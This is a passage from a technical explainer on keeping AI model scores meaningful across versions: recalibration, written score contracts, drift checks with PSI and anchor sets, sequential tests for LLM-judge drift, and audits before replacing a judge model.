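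Supervised examples can also reduce accuracy on other kinds of question. In the RLCR experiments on mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained the model on 500 supervised examples of reasoning about uncertainty before the reinforcement learning. On other subjects, this lowered the ECE from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

### Choosing between repair and prevention

The methods differ in the labels and work they require and in whether they change the model's answers:

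| Method | Labels | Work | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | A few hundred answers from the intended use | Fit one or two numbers | None |
| Calibration replay | About 200 examples per task | Rescore the examples and refit the cut-offs | None, but prediction sets may grow |
| Separate classifier | Many labelled answers from the current model | Train and run a second model | None |
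| RLCR or DCPO | Training questions with answers a program can check | A reinforcement learning run | From small gains to losses of several points |
| Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning | Correct answers, 5,000 examples per task in Xie and colleagues' experiment | A further training run | Gain or loss, depending on the examples |

An organisation that uses another company's model usually cannot change its training, so it can only fit a recalibration map or a classifier. This also takes less work than training when the scores still rank cases well. Training is better when the scores have collapsed or rank cases badly, because no map will help. Developers who train on verifiable rewards already have the labels they need for this training, but it is less useful for tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically.

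Training and recalibration work well together because training can improve the ranking of the scores, and a recalibration map can then correct their level for a particular use. Even after RLCR or DCPO, calibration errors on some questions were large enough to make a 0.95 threshold unreliable without new labels.

A fitted map or cut-off applies to only one model version, so the developer has to refit it after each round. Shihab and colleagues tested this routine over sequences of supervised tasks, and the refitted cut-offs worked at each step, but they did not test it over rounds of reinforcement learning. The argument about ranks would still apply there, because it does not depend on how the model changed, but the prediction sets might become much larger if the new model ranked the answers badly.

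It is less certain whether calibration from training survives the next round. The main experiments on RLCR, DCPO, CAPO and supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning measure the model at the end of calibration training, not after a further round of ordinary training. The closest evidence comes from CalibSFT, whose effect lasts through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round also rewards calibration.

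The likely effect of further training on a model trained with RLCR depends on the next round's reward. Rewarding only correctness might make the model underconfident, because its accuracy could rise while its stated confidence stays the same. A reward model that favours high confidence could make it overconfident again. A developer could test this by training a model with RLCR, putting it through two more rounds without the calibration term, and measuring its calibration on the same labelled questions after each round.

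## Specifying what a score means and monitoring it

Recalibration gives a score a known meaning for one model version and one kind of input. The people who set thresholds on the score often work on another team or at another company, so they need that meaning in writing. A *score contract* is a written statement of what a score means, which inputs and model version it covers, how much error is acceptable, and how someone will check it.

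### The fields of a score contract

Suppose a messaging service uses a guard model to look for threats of violence. The contract for its risk score might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | At least two of three trained reviewers label the message a threat under version 4 of the content policy |
| Population | English text messages between users, excluding those the spam filter removed |
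| Scale | Probability of the event, from 0 to 1, stored to four decimal places |
| Model version | Guard model 2.3, instruction text 7, serving software build 118 |
| Tolerated calibration error | Of the messages scored 0.75 to 0.85, between 70% and 90% are threats |
| Permitted uses | Hiding messages that score at least 0.80 until a person has reviewed them; not suspending accounts |
| Check | Each month, reviewers label 200 random messages scored 0.75 to 0.85, with an alarm if fewer than 148 or more than 172 are threats |
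| On failure | The service stops hiding messages automatically, reviewers check everything above 0.50, and the developer refits the threshold within five working days |

The event's definition includes who decides and under which policy, because reviewers with different rules would label different messages as threats. The event also has to be the outcome that matters to the service. User reports are cheaper than reviewers' labels, but a score that predicts reports may not predict threats. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) uses a similar contract that lists both the observable label and the property it stands for.

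The population has to be specific enough for someone to draw a random sample from it. If the service starts accepting messages in Spanish, the contract doesn't cover them until someone has checked the score on Spanish messages.

A probability has a simple scale. For a reward-model score, the developer would also have to give the reference responses that set the zero point. For a confidence score, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend saying whether the score is an answer probability or a stated confidence.

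The model version includes the instructions and serving software as well as the weights, because all of them can change the output. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a contract format that uses digital fingerprints to identify both the model file and the kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the model's calculations.

The tolerated error applies to scores near the threshold, where a change in what a score means affects decisions. An average such as the expected calibration error (ECE) could be small even when the error near the threshold is large.

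The alarm limits are narrower than the tolerated range to allow for sampling error. If 80% of the messages in the band are threats, the monthly check raises a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the share drops to 70%, the check detects the drop about 88% of the time. With alarm limits at 70% and 90%, it would detect that drop only about half the time.

The permitted uses matter because the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hiding a harmless message for an hour does much less harm than wrongly suspending an account, so the two decisions need different thresholds and perhaps different tolerances.

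Teams should agree in advance on what to do when a score fails, or they will argue about it while the faulty score is in use. The format in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* offers three levels of response: record the failure, add a safeguard, or fall back to another version.

### A borrowed term

"Score contract" adapts the term *data contract* from data engineering and is not itself an established term. Bitol's *Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)* (2025) defines a data contract as an agreement between the producer of a dataset and its consumers. Such a contract covers the data's structure and quality, the level of service, and the people responsible. In version 3.1.0 of the standard, Bitol added a way to schedule checks of the promised service level.

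A data contract can cover a model's scores without specifying what they mean. *Fraud Detection ML Scores*, a template from the data-quality company Soda, includes checks that scores are recent, fall within the allowed range, agree with the predicted labels and carry a properly formatted model version. If the share of fraud among transactions scored 0.9 fell from 90% to 50%, the scores could still pass all of these checks.

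Researchers also use "contract" to mean the conditions of an evaluation. *Contract-Explicit Evaluation* (2026) argues that a performance figure describes a model and an evaluation procedure together, not the model alone. A score contract applies the same idea to a single score.

### How tests, lenders and hospitals keep scores comparable

Examination boards write new versions of a test every year, and some versions are harder than others. They use *test equating* to convert the results so that a reported score stands for the same ability whichever version a student took. In a common design, the versions share some questions, called anchor items.

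Suppose last year's students averaged 60 on the main test and 15 on the anchor items, and this year's averaged 64 and 17. In past results, each extra point on the anchor items goes with three more on the main test, so this year's students would have averaged about 66 on last year's test. They scored 64, so the new test is about two points harder, and the board adds two points to every score. Without the anchor items, the board could not tell whether the test was harder or the group was weaker.

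Equating works only if both versions measure the same thing about equally reliably. A model that reorders cases or collapses fails this condition. Zhang and Yang tried converting language-model judges' scores with a straight line, fitted from old to new scores on 24 anchor proposals. For the Qwen pair, the line overcorrected and slightly increased the average gap. The old Gemma judge had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the slope, and the line made the average gap more than 13 times as large.

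Lenders often tie credit scores to fixed odds of repayment. For example, a lender can set 600 to mean odds of 50 to 1 and let every 20 points double the odds:

score = 600 + 20·log₂(odds / 50).

If borrowers who score 600 on a new model repay at odds of only 25 to 1, the lender converts their score to 580, the score that stands for those odds. A cut-off of 600 then means the same as it did under the old model. The conversion requires records of who repaid, and the relationship between scores and repayment can change again when the economy does.

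These records take time to arrive. *Selling a Credit Score*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a wait of 12 months for consumer loans and 24 to 36 months for company loans. It describes how a bank tests a purchased score on its own past customers before adopting it, and negotiates a monitoring contract with the seller. This arrangement is probably the closest commercial precedent for a score contract.

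In medicine, researchers compare the number of events a risk model predicts with the number that occur. EuroSCORE, published in 1999, estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. Surgery became safer, and by 2010 the logistic version of the model predicted a death rate of about 7.6% in a large international sample in which 3.9% of patients died. The developers published a new version in 2012. Keeping the same version would not have helped, because the population had changed while the model stayed the same.

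If a high risk score leads doctors to treat a patient and the treatment works, the predicted event doesn't happen, so the score looks too high. Some AI scores have the same problem. A contract can avoid it by defining an event that the response to the score doesn't affect. For example, a score could predict whether reviewers would consider a message a threat, which hiding the message doesn't change, rather than whether the threatened violence will happen, which hiding the message could prevent.

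### Comparing score distributions

The cheapest check compares the distribution of current scores with an earlier one and needs no labels. One measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Another, common in credit scoring, is the *population stability index* (PSI). One divides the scores into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (new share − old share)·log(new share / old share).

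A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. In this invented example, a program accepts answers with a confidence above 0.95:

| | Below 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 | PSI | Accuracy above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 30% | 50% | – | 97% |
| Easier questions | 10% | 15% | 75% | 0.27 | 97% |
| Overconfident new version | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0 | 85% |

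The easier questions produce a large PSI, although the threshold still works. With the overconfident version, PSI does not change even though the program accepts five times as many wrong answers. A shift in the distribution is therefore a useful reason to investigate, but a stable distribution is weak evidence that the threshold is safe.

Scoring the same stored inputs with both model versions makes the comparison more informative, because any difference beyond random variation must come from the model or its software. In the earlier example of a guard model whose scores all fell by 0.5, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.20. With 1,000 messages scored by each version, chance alone produces a distance above about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so the test would easily detect the change. With 100,000 messages each, that threshold falls to 0.006, and the test would also flag changes too small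 to matter.

Some companies use the distribution of scores to correct them automatically. *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the fraud-detection company Feedzai runs for several dozen clients, each with its own thresholds. A threshold of 0.9 might select the riskiest 1% of transactions under one model and 5% or 0.1% under the next. Fraud labels arrive late or not at all, and asking every client to change its thresholds would take weeks.

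The system therefore maps each new model's scores onto a fixed reference distribution. If 0.9 marks the riskiest 1% in that distribution, a transaction at the 99th percentile of the new model's scores also receives 0.9. Feedzai fits this map separately for each client, because the same model produces different score distributions on different clients' transactions. The number of unlabelled transactions needed is approximately

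n = z²(1 − a) / (δ²a),

where a is the share flagged, δ is the acceptable relative error in that share, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To flag 1% of transactions to within a tenth of that share, the formula gives about 38,000 transactions. To flag 0.1%, it gives about 384,000.

This keeps the number of alerts steady after an update, but the share that are fraudulent may still change. If the provider fits the new map during a wave of fraud, it will mistake the additional high scores for an effect of the new model and scale them down. Scoring the same transactions with both models avoids this. Patent claims published on uspto.report describe such a method, in which the old and new threat models receive equivalent data and an increasing function adjusts the scores that are compared with customers' thresholds.

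### Labelled samples near the threshold

Checking whether a score's meaning has changed requires labels. Providers' documentation of general-purpose models usually omits calibration results, which compare scores with labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the benchmarks in those reports already judge each answer right or wrong, so providers would only need to add a confidence score for each answer to calculate calibration.

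Suppose the contract for an invoice reader promises that 95% of answers scored around 0.95 are right, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 90%. The approximate number of labels is

n = [(1.645·√(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842·√(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150.

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Because the number of errors must be a whole number, the actual test only comes close to these targets. With 150 labels and an alarm at 13 errors, the false-alarm rate is 4% and the chance of detection is 75%. With 170 labels and an alarm at 14 errors, they are 5% and 81%. Detecting a smaller change takes many more labels, about 820 for a fall to 93%.

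The labels should come from answers near the threshold. Suppose a tenth of the accepted answers score close to 0.95 and are right only 85% of the time, while the rest are right 99.4% of the time. A random sample of accepted answers would show about 98% accuracy, even though the operator was losing money on the answers near the threshold. A random sample is still useful for estimating the total number of errors.

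Labeling examples near the threshold matters even more when the event is rare. In the guard example, 0.16% of the unflagged messages were harmful before the scores fell by 0.5, and 0.31% were harmful afterwards. A random sample of 300 unflagged messages would contain about one harmful message or none in either case. But among messages scoring from 1.5 to 2, just below the threshold, the harmful share rises from 2% to 8%, so a sample of 300 of them would contain about 6 harmful messages before the drop and 25 after.

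Errors in the labels can look like errors in the model. If reviewers mislabel 3% of answers in each direction, a model that is right 95% of the time appears to be right 92.3% of the time. An operator who compares this figure with a promised 95% may raise a false alarm. Most of this problem goes away if the same reviewers label answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which.

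On some tasks, people disagree too much for a single label to count as the truth. Across 36,464 submissions to a machine-learning conference, Guo found that one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. A contract for ratings of research papers would have to use the average of several reviewers, or an outcome such as the final decision, and set a wide tolerance.

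Repeating a valid test also creates false alarms. An operator who runs the 150-label test every week has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even though each test's false-alarm rate is 4%. A test for continuous monitoring has to control the false-alarm rate over the whole period.

### Anchor sets

When a language model judges a product's output and the ratings fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these cases with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items with fixed human labels. The current judge repeatedly rescores the anchors. A decline in the product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge.

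For each anchor, Li calculates the rescaled gap

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the human agree. Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores the whole anchor set, and the average gap g₀ becomes the baseline. The baseline doesn't have to be 0.5, so a judge that has always been lenient causes no alarm.

The test works like a series of bets against the judge being unchanged. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

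1 + λ·(g₀ − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using earlier results only and kept small enough that the wealth never becomes negative. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, with g − g₀ in place of g₀ − g.

If the judge hasn't changed, the average gap is still g₀ and the multiplier averages 1, so nobody can expect to profit. If the judge has become harsher, the first gambler tends to win. For example, suppose g₀ = 0.5, λ = 1, and a new judge scores every anchor 0.2 lower. Each gap is 0.4, so the first gambler's wealth grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors. If the scores dropped by only 0.05, it would pass 100 after 187 anchors.

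Ville's inequality limits how often this happens by luck. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. On a dataset with five criteria, Li runs ten such bets, one in each direction for each criterion, and raises an alarm when any reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long monitoring continues and however often someone checks.

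A similar sequential test watches the product. A cheap judge scores every item, a stronger judge scores some of them, and the test looks for a fall in quality on each criterion and topic. Li combines the two tests with a waiting period of W items:

- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test, or within W items after it, the verdict is "judge".
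- If the product test raises an alarm and the anchor test doesn't follow within W items, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.

With W = 300, a product alarm at item 500 and an anchor alarm at item 700 lead to the verdict "judge". The verdict is also "judge" if both the product and the judge have changed, because a changed judge's ratings can't be trusted as evidence about the product.

### Detection and false alarms

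Li tested the method on HelpSteer2 and on TL;DR, a set of summaries that people had rated. Each run contained 1,200 items, and any change began at item 300. The judge scored one of 200 anchors after every five items. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which changed average scores by between −0.01 and +0.07. In another, the judge stayed the same but received stricter instructions.

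| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of the judge detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Median delay in detecting it | 498 items | 555 items |
| Stricter instructions attributed to the judge, W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Decline in the product attributed to the product | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, anchor test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

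Li describes the rolling z-test as the usual practice in industry. It compares recent gaps with the baseline and applies a 5% threshold after every new anchor score, so a run of 1,200 items gives it up to 240 chances to raise a false alarm. On HelpSteer2, 16 of its 60 alarms in the replacement test came before the judge had changed. Page–Hinkley, an older sequential method, produced few false alarms after Li tuned it on unchanged streams, but it detected the replacement in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs.

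The 60 out of 60 detections seem to include two false alarms raised before the change. Li gives a detection rate of 97% for the same setting in the comparison with the other tests, apparently because that figure excludes such alarms. Moving from a Pro model to a Flash model also changes the product tier, so it may differ from a routine update.

Li never saw the judge's replacement blamed on the product, but this was largely due to the design, since the new judge was more lenient and the product test responds only to falling scores. The stricter instructions are a harder test because they lowered the scores. On HelpSteer2, the verdict was wrong in 29 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 items, and in 10 with a waiting period of 300.

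The method also needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one anchor score every 20 items, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, this smaller set-up wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs, because the product test reacted before the anchor test. The full set-up costs about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every item, including 20 percentage points for anchor scoring.

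### When anchors mislead

Anchors can show that a judge has changed without showing how much its scores have changed on current inputs. Zhang and Yang measured the change on anchors and on other proposals for several pairs of judges. The newer Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the other proposals. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the change was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on the other proposals (0.73). An operator can reduce this problem by choosing anchors from recent inputs, with extra items near the threshold, but still needs some labeled current inputs to set a new threshold.

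Li also pools the anchors over all topics. If a judge became stricter only about computer code, and code made up a tenth of the anchors, the average change would be a tenth of the change on code and much harder to detect.

Anchors can leak into a model's training data. A judge that has memorised the human labels could agree with them on the anchors while drifting on other items. Li's anchors come from public datasets, so the judges may have been trained on them. In Guo's study, Claude Opus 5.5 named the first authors of 27 conference papers from their titles alone and made no mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers that it reported recognising, when about 5 acceptances were expected. Operators should therefore keep anchors private and out of training data, including their own fine-tuning data.

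The human labels can become outdated too. If a content policy changes, the gap between an unchanged judge's scores and the old labels will stay the same, so the anchor test will not detect that the score no longer measures what the operator wants. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time and calculating a new baseline. If the operator replaces only some of the anchors each time, the remaining ones can be used to compare the old and new baselines, as in test equating.

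### An audit before replacing a judge

Li's method watches for changes that nobody announced. When a developer plans to replace a judge, an audit can take place before the new one makes any decisions. Zhang and Yang propose one that takes about 200 calls to the models. Their anchor set had 48 proposals: 12 sound ones, 12 with serious flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The audit asks these questions in order:

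1. Have the scores collapsed? This is the case if more than half of the anchors get the same score, or if the average scores of sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart. The developer should then withhold the new judge.
2. Has the ranking changed by more than random variation? This is the case if the two versions agree less with each other than either does with itself in a repeated run. The developer should then rescore the items with the new judge or keep the old one.
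3. Do the versions make different accept-or-reject decisions on more than 10% of the anchors? If so, and the ranking is intact, the developer should calibrate the new scores on the anchors.

Calibration comes last because it can't repair a collapse or a reordering.

Zhang and Yang set the limits after seeing much of their data, then tested them on two new pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 made different decisions on 12.5% of the anchors, and two DeepSeek models differed on 16.7%. Neither new judge had collapsed, so the verdict was to calibrate in both cases. Calibration removed only part of the disagreement between the GPT models on other proposals.

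These tests applied only the limits for collapse and disagreement and did not check ranking. On the anchors, the rank correlation between the two GPT versions was 0.85, while repeated runs of the same version reached 0.89 and 0.92. So under the audit's rule, the developer should have rescored the proposals instead of calibrating. The same applies to the Qwen pair, which Zhang and Yang treat as mainly a shift. The ranking rule probably needs a margin, since with enough data even a trivial reordering would fail it.

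A developer who can't rescore everything can rescore some items as anchors and convert the old scores of the rest. In a simulation with the Qwen pair, selecting by the old scores found 78% of the new judge's top 30% of proposals. Using new scores for the anchors and converted scores for the rest raised this to 83%. With 80 to 150 new scores and a more elaborate statistical model, the figure rose to 90% to 94%.

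The audit can be small if the anchors are well chosen. For Qwen and Gemma, 16 to 24 anchors gave the same verdict as the full set at least 94% of the time, provided they included both sound and flawed proposals. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws couldn't be used to compare sound and flawed proposals. Small audits are less reliable when the result is close to a limit. For the GPT pair, whose disagreement was just above 10%, smaller anchor sets gave the same verdict as the full set only about 70% of the time, so a developer in that position should score a larger sample.

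### Fixing the model version

The simplest way to stop a model change from altering a score is to keep using the same version. Guo recommends that people who use language models as reviewers stay on one version, report which one it is, and validate any threshold against human decisions for each version. A program should therefore request a dated version where the provider offers one, and store the version name with every score.

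Zhang and Yang point out that a provider can change how it runs a dated model version without announcing it. Anchor checks are therefore still useful with a fixed version, though they can be less frequent. An organisation that runs an open model itself can keep the weights and software unchanged, but it then has to maintain both.

Keeping the same model version can also make decisions worse over time, because fraudsters adapt to it and new kinds of input appear. Correia and colleagues describe companies that keep outdated fraud models because changing every client's threshold is too much work. In their system, clients instead request a score for a purpose, such as card fraud, and the provider chooses the model. This makes upgrades easy, but clients then depend on the provider to keep the score's meaning the same. Their contract should specify a maximum calibration error as well as a stable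 number of alerts.

A provider can also retire a version that users want to keep, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study of essay scores. Since leading companies release new versions every few months, an operator should plan for a model's replacement when adopting it. While the old version is available, the operator can have it score the anchors and a sample of recent inputs at least twice. The repeated scores show how much its scores vary by chance, which the audit needs and nobody can measure after the version is gone.

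During the changeover, both versions can score the same live inputs while only the old one makes decisions. The operator can then label cases near the threshold, especially those on which the versions disagree, and set the new threshold before the old version is retired. Disagreements will be overrepresented among the labeled cases, so the operator has to weight them by how common they are in live inputs, or the estimated error rate will be too high. If the provider leaves too little time for this, the safe choice is to send more cases to human reviewers until there are enough labels.
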